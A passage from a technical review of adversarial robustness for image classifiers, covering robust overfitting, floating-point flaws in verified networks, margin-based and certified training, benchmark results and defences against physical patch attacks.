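once ε is more than about d^(−1/4)/4. The group proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, apart from a factor of log d.

A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of n examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Each weight then has an error of about σ/√n. On a new clean input, these d errors are multiplied by random values and mostly cancel, so they barely change the score, which is about d. A one-step attack makes the errors add up, which lowers the score by about 0.8εdσ/√n. Keeping this reduction below d requires n to exceed about 0.64ε²σ², where σ² is proportional to √d.

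Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, and so does multiplying the number of pixel values by 16. The formula gives rates of growth, not absolute numbers for real photographs. An algorithm with the right prior knowledge about the classes could need fewer examples.

The kind of data matters too. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example again suffices. Handwritten digits are similar, since most of their pixels are almost black or white. In the group's experiments on digits, adversarially trained networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack. Adding a layer that rounds values this way reduced the number of digits needed for training but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

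On CIFAR-10, their network classified about 87% of clean test pictures correctly, but only 47% under attack. Its accuracy on training pictures under attack was about 50 percentage points higher than on test pictures under attack. The inner search cannot easily explain this gap, because both accuracies were measured with the same kind of attack. The network had learned a margin around the training pictures that did not extend to new ones.

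#### When more training makes robustness worse

Continuing to train can widen the gap. Long training rarely harms accuracy on new pictures in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training, and called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, error under attack fell briefly after the first planned reduction in the size of the weight updates, then rose on test pictures while continuing to fall on training pictures. The table shows errors on test pictures under an iterative attack.

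| Pictures | Budget | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | L∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low because the researchers selected them using the test set. An engineer would have to choose when to stop training using a separate validation set. The final L∞ error on ImageNet was also unstable, varying by about nine percentage points over the last five epochs. But error increased after its lowest point on every dataset and under both norms.

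Robust overfitting has a different cause from catastrophic overfitting, in which the search stops finding dangerous perturbations even on training pictures. In robust overfitting, the search still works, but the robustness it produces does not carry over to new pictures. Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting. Of the remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled pictures sometimes produced a more robust model than early stopping, as one would expect if a shortage of data were the cause.

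Theory leaves some room for improvement. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that large networks exist which fit their training data almost perfectly under attack and still perform well on new data. The proof assumes well-separated classes, data of good quality and a suitable perturbation size, and it does not show that ordinary training would find such networks. Shi, Liu and Cao also conclude that some gap between robustness on training data and on new data is unavoidable.

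### Rounding in a proof of robustness

Some programs replace the search with a complete verifier, which proves whether any perturbation within the budget can change a picture's label. In principle this removes the search error, but most verifiers use exact arithmetic or their own rounding, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change a logit slightly, as the comparisons of GPUs showed.

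Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for pictures on which this difference makes a proof false. They took pictures that the verifier MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened each one until the verifier could only just confirm its robustness. The verifier then supplied the perturbation that came closest to changing the label. Finally, Jia and Rinard randomly changed the pixel values by less than a millionth, hoping that rounding errors would change the result.

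They tested 32 pictures from each of two collections, using five ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a perturbation within the budget that changed the label, although the verifier had ruled this out. The results depended strongly on the software. On CIFAR-10, a fast calculation method with larger rounding errors failed for 25 of the 32 pictures, while the other four methods each failed for 6 to 16.

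The final search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class led by less than 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ logits, and the largest lead it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. A lead of one thousandth of a logit would have prevented every failure the search found. But the search was not exhaustive, so this figure is only an indication of η, not a limit on it.

Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for a budget of 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999 to allow for rounding error. This small reserve gives a guarantee only if someone has proved that the rounding error is smaller than the reserve. An attacker who supplies the network can also make that error much larger.

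*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a digit classifier with a hidden switch, built from huge weights that cancel with a rounding error. In double-precision arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the number format rounds 10²⁰ + 2020 to 10²⁰. Making the top left pixel slightly brighter operated the switch and changed the predicted digit. The verifier MIPVerify reported that perturbations within the budget could cause errors on 4.38% of the test pictures, the same as for the original network, when the true figure was 100%.

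The switch depends on an exact cancellation, which makes it as fragile as a minimal perturbation. Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% but either disabled the switch or made it visible to the verifier. When the switch still worked, the verifier detected the problem on 98.3% of the test pictures. This remedy works because ordinary networks have plenty of margin against tiny changes to their weights. The group expects other numerical attacks would get around it.

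#### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray's condition includes the term ρ because rounding can shift the score by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. A larger L cannot account for this shift, because L limits how far the score moves in proportion to the distance between the inputs.

To see whether this matters in practice, Murray tested a certifier that omitted ρ. Its calculations were exact and formally verified, but it assumed that the network's arithmetic was exact too. He searched near the decision boundary and found false certificates for all three networks he examined. The certified budgets in these cases were tiny, as the table shows.

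| Number format of the network | L2 budgets at which certificates were false |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the standard budgets for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, the search found no false certificate for any ordinary test picture on the 32-bit networks. The missing allowance didn't matter there because most pictures had a lead far above the requirement and L overstated the network's sensitivity. With 16-bit numbers, which many systems use to save time and memory, the largest budget in the table is about 6% of the smallest standard one, which leaves less room for rounding error.

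Tampering again changed the result when Murray added a large constant to one layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the next. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in practice they increased the rounding error about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates at the standard budget. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier let it refute 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates.

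Murray's own certifier, which includes ρ, rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. Including ρ only slightly reduced the share of pictures the certifier could certify, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network before deployment recovered most of the loss. Engineers at the car-parts maker Continental (2026) have also announced a verifier that allows for different orders of addition and detects hidden switches of this kind. They presented slides on it in February 2026 and are still preparing a publication.

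### The wrong set of perturbations

A correct proof still covers only the perturbations within its budget. Murray's standard budget for CIFAR-10 is an L2 length of 0.141. This allows a change of about two thirds of a grey level in each of a picture's 3,072 values, or 36 grey levels in a single value. A sticker that covers a tenth of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5 has a length of about 8.8, more than 60 times the budget.

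The usual L∞ budget for adversarial training, 8/255, does not cover such changes either, because it lets no pixel value change by more than 0.031. The sticker changes pixel values by up to 16 times this limit, and a shadow that halves a pixel value of 0.6 changes it by nearly ten times the limit. The model may still answer correctly in both cases, but no measurement made during training guarantees that it will.

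Raising the budget until it includes stickers does not work, because the budget would then also include changes that erase all the evidence. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, since no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. With ten equally common classes, no classifier could then be right more than 10% of the time.

A model's L∞ margin also doesn't determine how it responds to a sticker. For example, two linear classifiers whose weights have absolute values that add up to 1 might both give a picture a score of 0.05. Both then have the same L∞ margin, since each can withstand any change of less than 0.05 per value. One spreads its weights evenly over the picture, while the other puts all its weight on an area covering 5% of it. A sticker over that area, changing each value by 0.5 in the worst direction, lowers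 the first score by 0.025 and the second by 0.5, so only the second classifier fails.

Athalye and colleagues examined the defence by Madry's group and found no misleading gradients in it, but noted that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited robustness under other distance measures. This observation about real networks fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result for concentric spheres.

### Which errors are largest

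These four errors cannot all be measured in the same unit. Poor search and rounding change the measured lead on a given picture, so both can appear as terms in η. If data are missing or the set of perturbations is poorly chosen, the engineer never measured the relevant lead. Comparing the effects of all four on accuracy gives only a rough ranking.

For a carefully trained image classifier, the largest source of error is probably the choice of which perturbations to train against, because even a large lead for the correct class within the perturbation budget doesn't limit what can happen outside it. Its first place is based more on geometry than on measurements. The second largest source is too little data, which leaves a gap of about 50 percentage points between training and test accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, even when the same attack is used for both.

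The search ranks third if it takes several steps or starts from a random point. In Wong's experiments, the best model trained with a one-step search scored less than five points below the model trained with seven steps, under the same strong attack. Both models may be less robust than that attack suggests, because it too finds only a lower bound on the worst loss. If the search collapses, its error ranks first, because the model then has no robustness left.

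Rounding uses up far less margin than the other three errors, unless someone has tampered with the network. It is also the only one of the four that an engineer can cover with a small, calculable reserve. Jia and Rinard overcame only leads smaller than a thousandth of a logit. No comparable figure exists for a photograph the model has never seen or a sticker that wasn't in its training.

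## Training for a margin: methods, results and costs

A defence withstands approximation errors if the margin it gains from training is larger than the sum of those errors. Methods for enlarging the margin differ in how they measure it and in what they assume about the inputs the model will receive.

### From straight boundaries to deep networks

The support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik described in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), is a linear classifier trained to have a wide input margin. If yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of example xᵢ, training will

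minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

An example with ξᵢ = 0 lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin. ξᵢ measures how far an example falls short of that distance, and C sets the penalty for falling short. Margin and accuracy can conflict. Suppose one class sits at 0 on a line and the other at 4, except for one example of the second class at 0.5. A boundary that classifies every example correctly has a margin of at most 0.25. A boundary at 2 misclassifies the example at 0.5 but gives all the others a margin of 2.

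Many training programs penalise ‖w‖² and call this weight decay. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, applied it to a linear classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens. Goodfellow's one-step attack with a budget of 0.25 had caused a 99% error rate on such a classifier. With weight decay, and with the starting weights set to the difference between the average three and the average seven, the error rate was 59% under attack and rose from 1.6% to 4% on clean digits.

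A deep network has no simple formula for the distance to its boundary. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate it from the network's slope at the input:

distance to class j ≈ (Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ⱼ) / ‖∇ₓZ(x)ᵧ − ∇ₓZ(x)ⱼ‖₂, where y is the correct class.

If a lead of 2 logits shrinks by 4 logits per unit of length, the estimated margin is 0.5. The estimate is too high if the slope steepens on the way to the boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues wrote in *MMA Training* (2018) that methods based on such local estimates had not yet achieved strong robustness.

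Their own method searches for the boundary. It sorts the training pictures into those the network currently gets right and those it gets wrong, and adjusts the weights θ to

minimise Σ over right answers of max(0, d_max − d_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ)) + β Σ over wrong answers of J_θ(xⱼ, yⱼ).

Here d_θ is the input margin, J_θ is an ordinary classification loss, β balances the two sums, and d_max is the margin beyond which training stops trying to move the boundary farther from a picture. Ding and colleagues proved that a suitable step to lower the loss at the nearest point on the boundary moves the boundary away from the picture. A minimal perturbation is fragile as an attack but useful in training because it locates the boundary. To find it, the program runs projected gradient descent with an initial budget, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the classification changes. The program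 overestimates the margin if the boundary is closer in another direction.

Ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation limit, ε, for every picture, whereas this method sets a separate distance for each. Galloway's group had also objected that a fixed ε ignores how far each example lies from the boundary. According to Ding and colleagues, training with an ε smaller than a picture's margin raises a lower bound on that margin, but training with a larger ε raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself might not grow.

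Ding's group reported better average accuracy than standard adversarial training over a range of attack sizes. But at the single size of 8/255, their model had 41.44% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and the Madry group's model had 44.04%, according to the late-2020 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Ding's group used a much narrower network, so these results don't show which training method is better.

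### Training for a larger budget than the test requires

Another way to obtain a reserve is to train for a larger ε than the model must withstand. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Their method calculates the range of values each layer can output instead of searching for a bad perturbation. If every input of a layer lies within r of a centre μ, every output lies within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the layer's weights. Repeating this through the network gives a lower bound on the correct class's logit and an upper bound on the logit of each other class. Training tries to keep the lower bound above all the upper bounds.

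These ranges never understate how much a value can vary, as a gradient search can, but they can be much too wide. If x₁ and x₂ may each vary by 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ may each vary by 0.2. The sum of these two differences is always zero, but the method treats them as unrelated and calculates that their sum may vary by 0.4.

In ordinary adversarial training, a margin can compensate for a poor search for perturbations. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes a network trained to recognise ten people. Training directly with a budget of 16 grey levels had made no progress, so the researchers started at 4 and repeatedly doubled the budget. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures under attacks of 7 and 20 steps.

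| Training budget (grey levels) | Clean pictures | Attack of 8, 7 steps | Attack of 8, 20 steps | Attack of 16, 7 steps | Attack of 16, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 65.1% | 46.6% | 17.2% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 31.5% | 9.6% |
| 16 | 90.6% | 76.0% | 73.6% | 45.7% | 36.0% |
| 32 | 80.9% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 47.9% | 43.6% |

With an attack budget of 8, the longer search lowered the accuracy of the network trained at 4 by about 18 percentage points, but lowered that of the network trained at 16 by only about 2. The extra margin made up for most of the error in the weaker search, which supports the fourth step of the argument from the defender's side. The benefit is limited, though. Training at 16 instead of 8 raised accuracy under the longer attack by 4 points but lowered it on clean pictures by 6, and training at 32 was worse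 on both measures.

### Random noise and random simulations

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the network's weights. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

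R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is the probability of the most frequent class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. If the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, R equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford's group used the same expression to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. Here it holds for a boundary of any shape, because it describes the majority vote rather than the network's answer to a single picture.

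With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. The program can only estimate p_A from samples, so it must also allow for sampling error. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A exceeds about 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23. A larger σ extends the radius, but the noise obscures more of the image.

Engineers usually also train the network on noisy pictures. In tests by Sutton and colleagues, such training alone did little against chosen perturbations, but adding the vote improves accuracy under attack. When Wu's group tested smoothing on the face pictures against a 20-step attack of L2 length 3, accuracy was 83.0% with σ = 1, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary network.

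Robot engineers randomise the simulator instead. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, varied features such as textures and lighting widely, so that reality might look to the network like one more variation. Training of this kind will

maximise over θ: E[R(θ, c)],

where c is a randomly drawn set of simulated conditions and R(θ, c) is the robot's performance under them. EOT has the same form, but there the attacker adjusts a pattern, whereas here the engineer adjusts a network.

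Because the objective is an average, it doesn't guarantee a margin in any single condition. Suppose one controller succeeds 99% of the time in 95% of the simulated conditions and always fails in the rest, while another succeeds 93% of the time in every condition. The first has the higher average, 94%, so training selects it. If the real factory resembles the conditions where that controller fails, the robot will always fail there.

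### Robust accuracy in 2026 and the effect of scale

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* as a common test because researchers' own evaluations often overestimated robustness. It tests models with AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy on its leaderboard at 8/255 was 65.87%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the best ordinary model on the same pictures.

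| Pictures and budget | Robust model, under attack | Robust model, clean | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four records date from 2024, as do the newest models on the leaderboard. These remain the best figures on this common test, but the lack of newer entries is only weak evidence that nobody has done better since.

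Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the records in *MeanSparse* by modifying networks that others had already made robust. Their method removes small deviations of a network's internal values from their averages. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 59.56% to 62.12% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they started from a WideResNet-94-16. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had reached 73.71% accuracy under attack with that design in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

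That network needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and trained mostly on artificial pictures from an image generator. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training pictures, so artificial data partly relieve the shortage that limited earlier networks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on data of different amounts and quality, then fitted formulas of the form

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

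L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and it depends on the quality of the artificial pictures.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power on more pictures, was about one percentage point more robust.

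But the formulas also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the 73.71% network needed. The group estimates that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong by a large factor, and better training methods could change the estimate. A smaller study by Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), had reached a similar conclusion.

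Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's group looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. The three people's average accuracy would be 90.46% across the whole test, assuming they got every other picture right. With the help of answers from GPT-4, the group classed 727 pictures as invalid because the attack had made the original label unclear or wrong. Some of these appeared to show a different animal.

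Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%. This correction favours the network, because the group looked for invalid pictures only among the network's mistakes. The reviewers also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of these tiny photographs were hard to recognise before any attack. Even so, a budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some pictures show, and no model should be expected to keep the original label for those.

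Larger budgets are much harder to withstand. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained with a ten-step search had an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

### Whether margin has to cost accuracy

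Robust models make more mistakes on clean pictures. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no clean accuracy had been published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, and the other two change little. The robust models also differ in their training data, so the gaps don't measure the effect of margin alone.

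*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for certain kinds of data. A numerical version of the argument uses one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak clue has an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. The weak clues' average has an expected value three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time.

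An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 moves that average to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack. More training data or computing power cannot remove this conflict, because the weak clues are both informative and easy to reverse.

Photographs may not have this structure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances between pictures of different classes in standard datasets and found them to be more than twice the usual perturbation budget, ε. When the distances are this large, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, because a picture changed by at most ε is still closer to its original than to any picture of another class. On this view, current training methods cause the accuracy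 loss, and better ones could remove it.

The two results are compatible because the classes in the first example overlap. The separation between photographs is only limited reassurance, because it applies to the pictures in a collection. Bartoldson's attacks produced new pictures between them, and people assigned some of these to a different class. A classifier that kept the original label everywhere within the budget would score perfectly on the benchmark but disagree with people about those pictures.

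Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argue that part of the loss in clean accuracy occurs because adversarial training pushes the boundary too far away in some directions, creating margin that the benchmark never tests. To limit this, they add training images with twice the usual perturbation and label them with an ordinary network's predictions. They report better clean accuracy without a loss of robustness at the tested budget.

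Whether such a margin is excessive depends on how closely the attacks a model faces match those it was trained on. A model that will only ever face perturbations of up to 8/255, found by the same search as in training, gains nothing from extra margin. In Wu's face experiment, the network trained at 16 hardly beat the one trained at 8 under the short search, and its advantage appeared only when the search improved. A method that trims the margin to fit one benchmark may remove the part that would have protected the model against a better search.

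A larger margin against one kind of change can also come with a smaller margin against another. Galloway's group cites tests on handwritten digits in which the adversarially trained network of Madry's group did worse than an undefended one. This happened when the testers rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, and also when they flipped five pixels.

For a user, the price also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right on 99.5% of clean pictures and never under attack, and the robust one has the scores in the table. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the robust model gives more correct answers only when

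75.28q > 5.9(1 − q),

which means that attacks must make up more than about 7% of inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. This treats every error as equally costly, so a system for which one successful attack would be disastrous could justify the price at a much lower rate.

### Glasses, stickers and clothing

A margin against digital perturbations gave only limited protection against attacks that someone could make as physical objects. Wu and colleagues tested adversarial patterns on glasses frames that covered 6.5% of a face image, and stickers on 40 images of stop signs. Against the glasses, the strongest version of adversarial training kept under 40% accuracy, and its accuracy on clean images was below 70%. Randomised smoothing kept less than 20%. Against the stickers, the best adversarially trained network stayed under 50%, while smoothing reached slightly over 60%.

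The size of the perturbation explains much of this. If the glasses change each value they cover by 0.5, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 49, which is about 40 times the radius of 1.23 that smoothing could certify with 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5.

Wu's group then trained on attacks shaped more like real ones. For each training picture, the program slid a grey rectangle across the image to find the most damaging position, then ran projected gradient descent inside the rectangle, changing each pixel by at most half its range. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a sign picture. After this training, accuracy was above 90% on the stop signs with stickers and about 95% on the full set of clean road signs. The networks also resisted the glasses much better, although these are not rectangular. They remained highly robust to adversarial patches that covered 20% of a face,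 twice the area used in training.

The main problem was that the networks had been trained on the wrong set of perturbations. Wu and colleagues rejected the explanation that the usual norm-bounded attacks are too hard to learn from, because the same networks did much better against the attacks they had been trained on.

They added all the patterns digitally and describe their results as a lower bound on robustness to real objects, since a printed pattern must also still work when captured by a camera. This is plausible unless the camera also weakens the evidence for the true class, in which case a real attack could succeed where the simulated one failed.

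Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to object detectors in *PBCAT*. They trained on small adversarial patches combined with faint noise of up to 4/255 over the whole picture, then tested on patterns, unseen in training, that would cover most of a person's clothing. Average precision was 60.2% against one such attack, 29.7 points higher than with the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against another.

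Training on patches alone had given poor protection against the clothing patterns. Larger patches did not help, and doubling their size greatly reduced robustness. Li and colleagues suggest that large patches hide too much of the object for the network to learn from. They also found that ordinary L∞ training gave some protection against patches, so digital margin is of some use there. These tests were again digital, and some used synthetic pictures. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that the earlier physical defences it reviews had been tested only against patches, so little is known about how they handle patterned clothing.

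Another type of defence, which finds a patch and removes it before the image reaches the detector, has been tested on printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes 540 frames taken with a phone at different angles and lighting levels. Defences that worked on digital files generally worked on the printed patch too, but one of the best digital methods did less well because it often mistook people for patches. Protection was weakest when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera directly. These defences do not increase the detector's margin, and Li's group found that they can fail when an attacker designs the pattern to defeat them.
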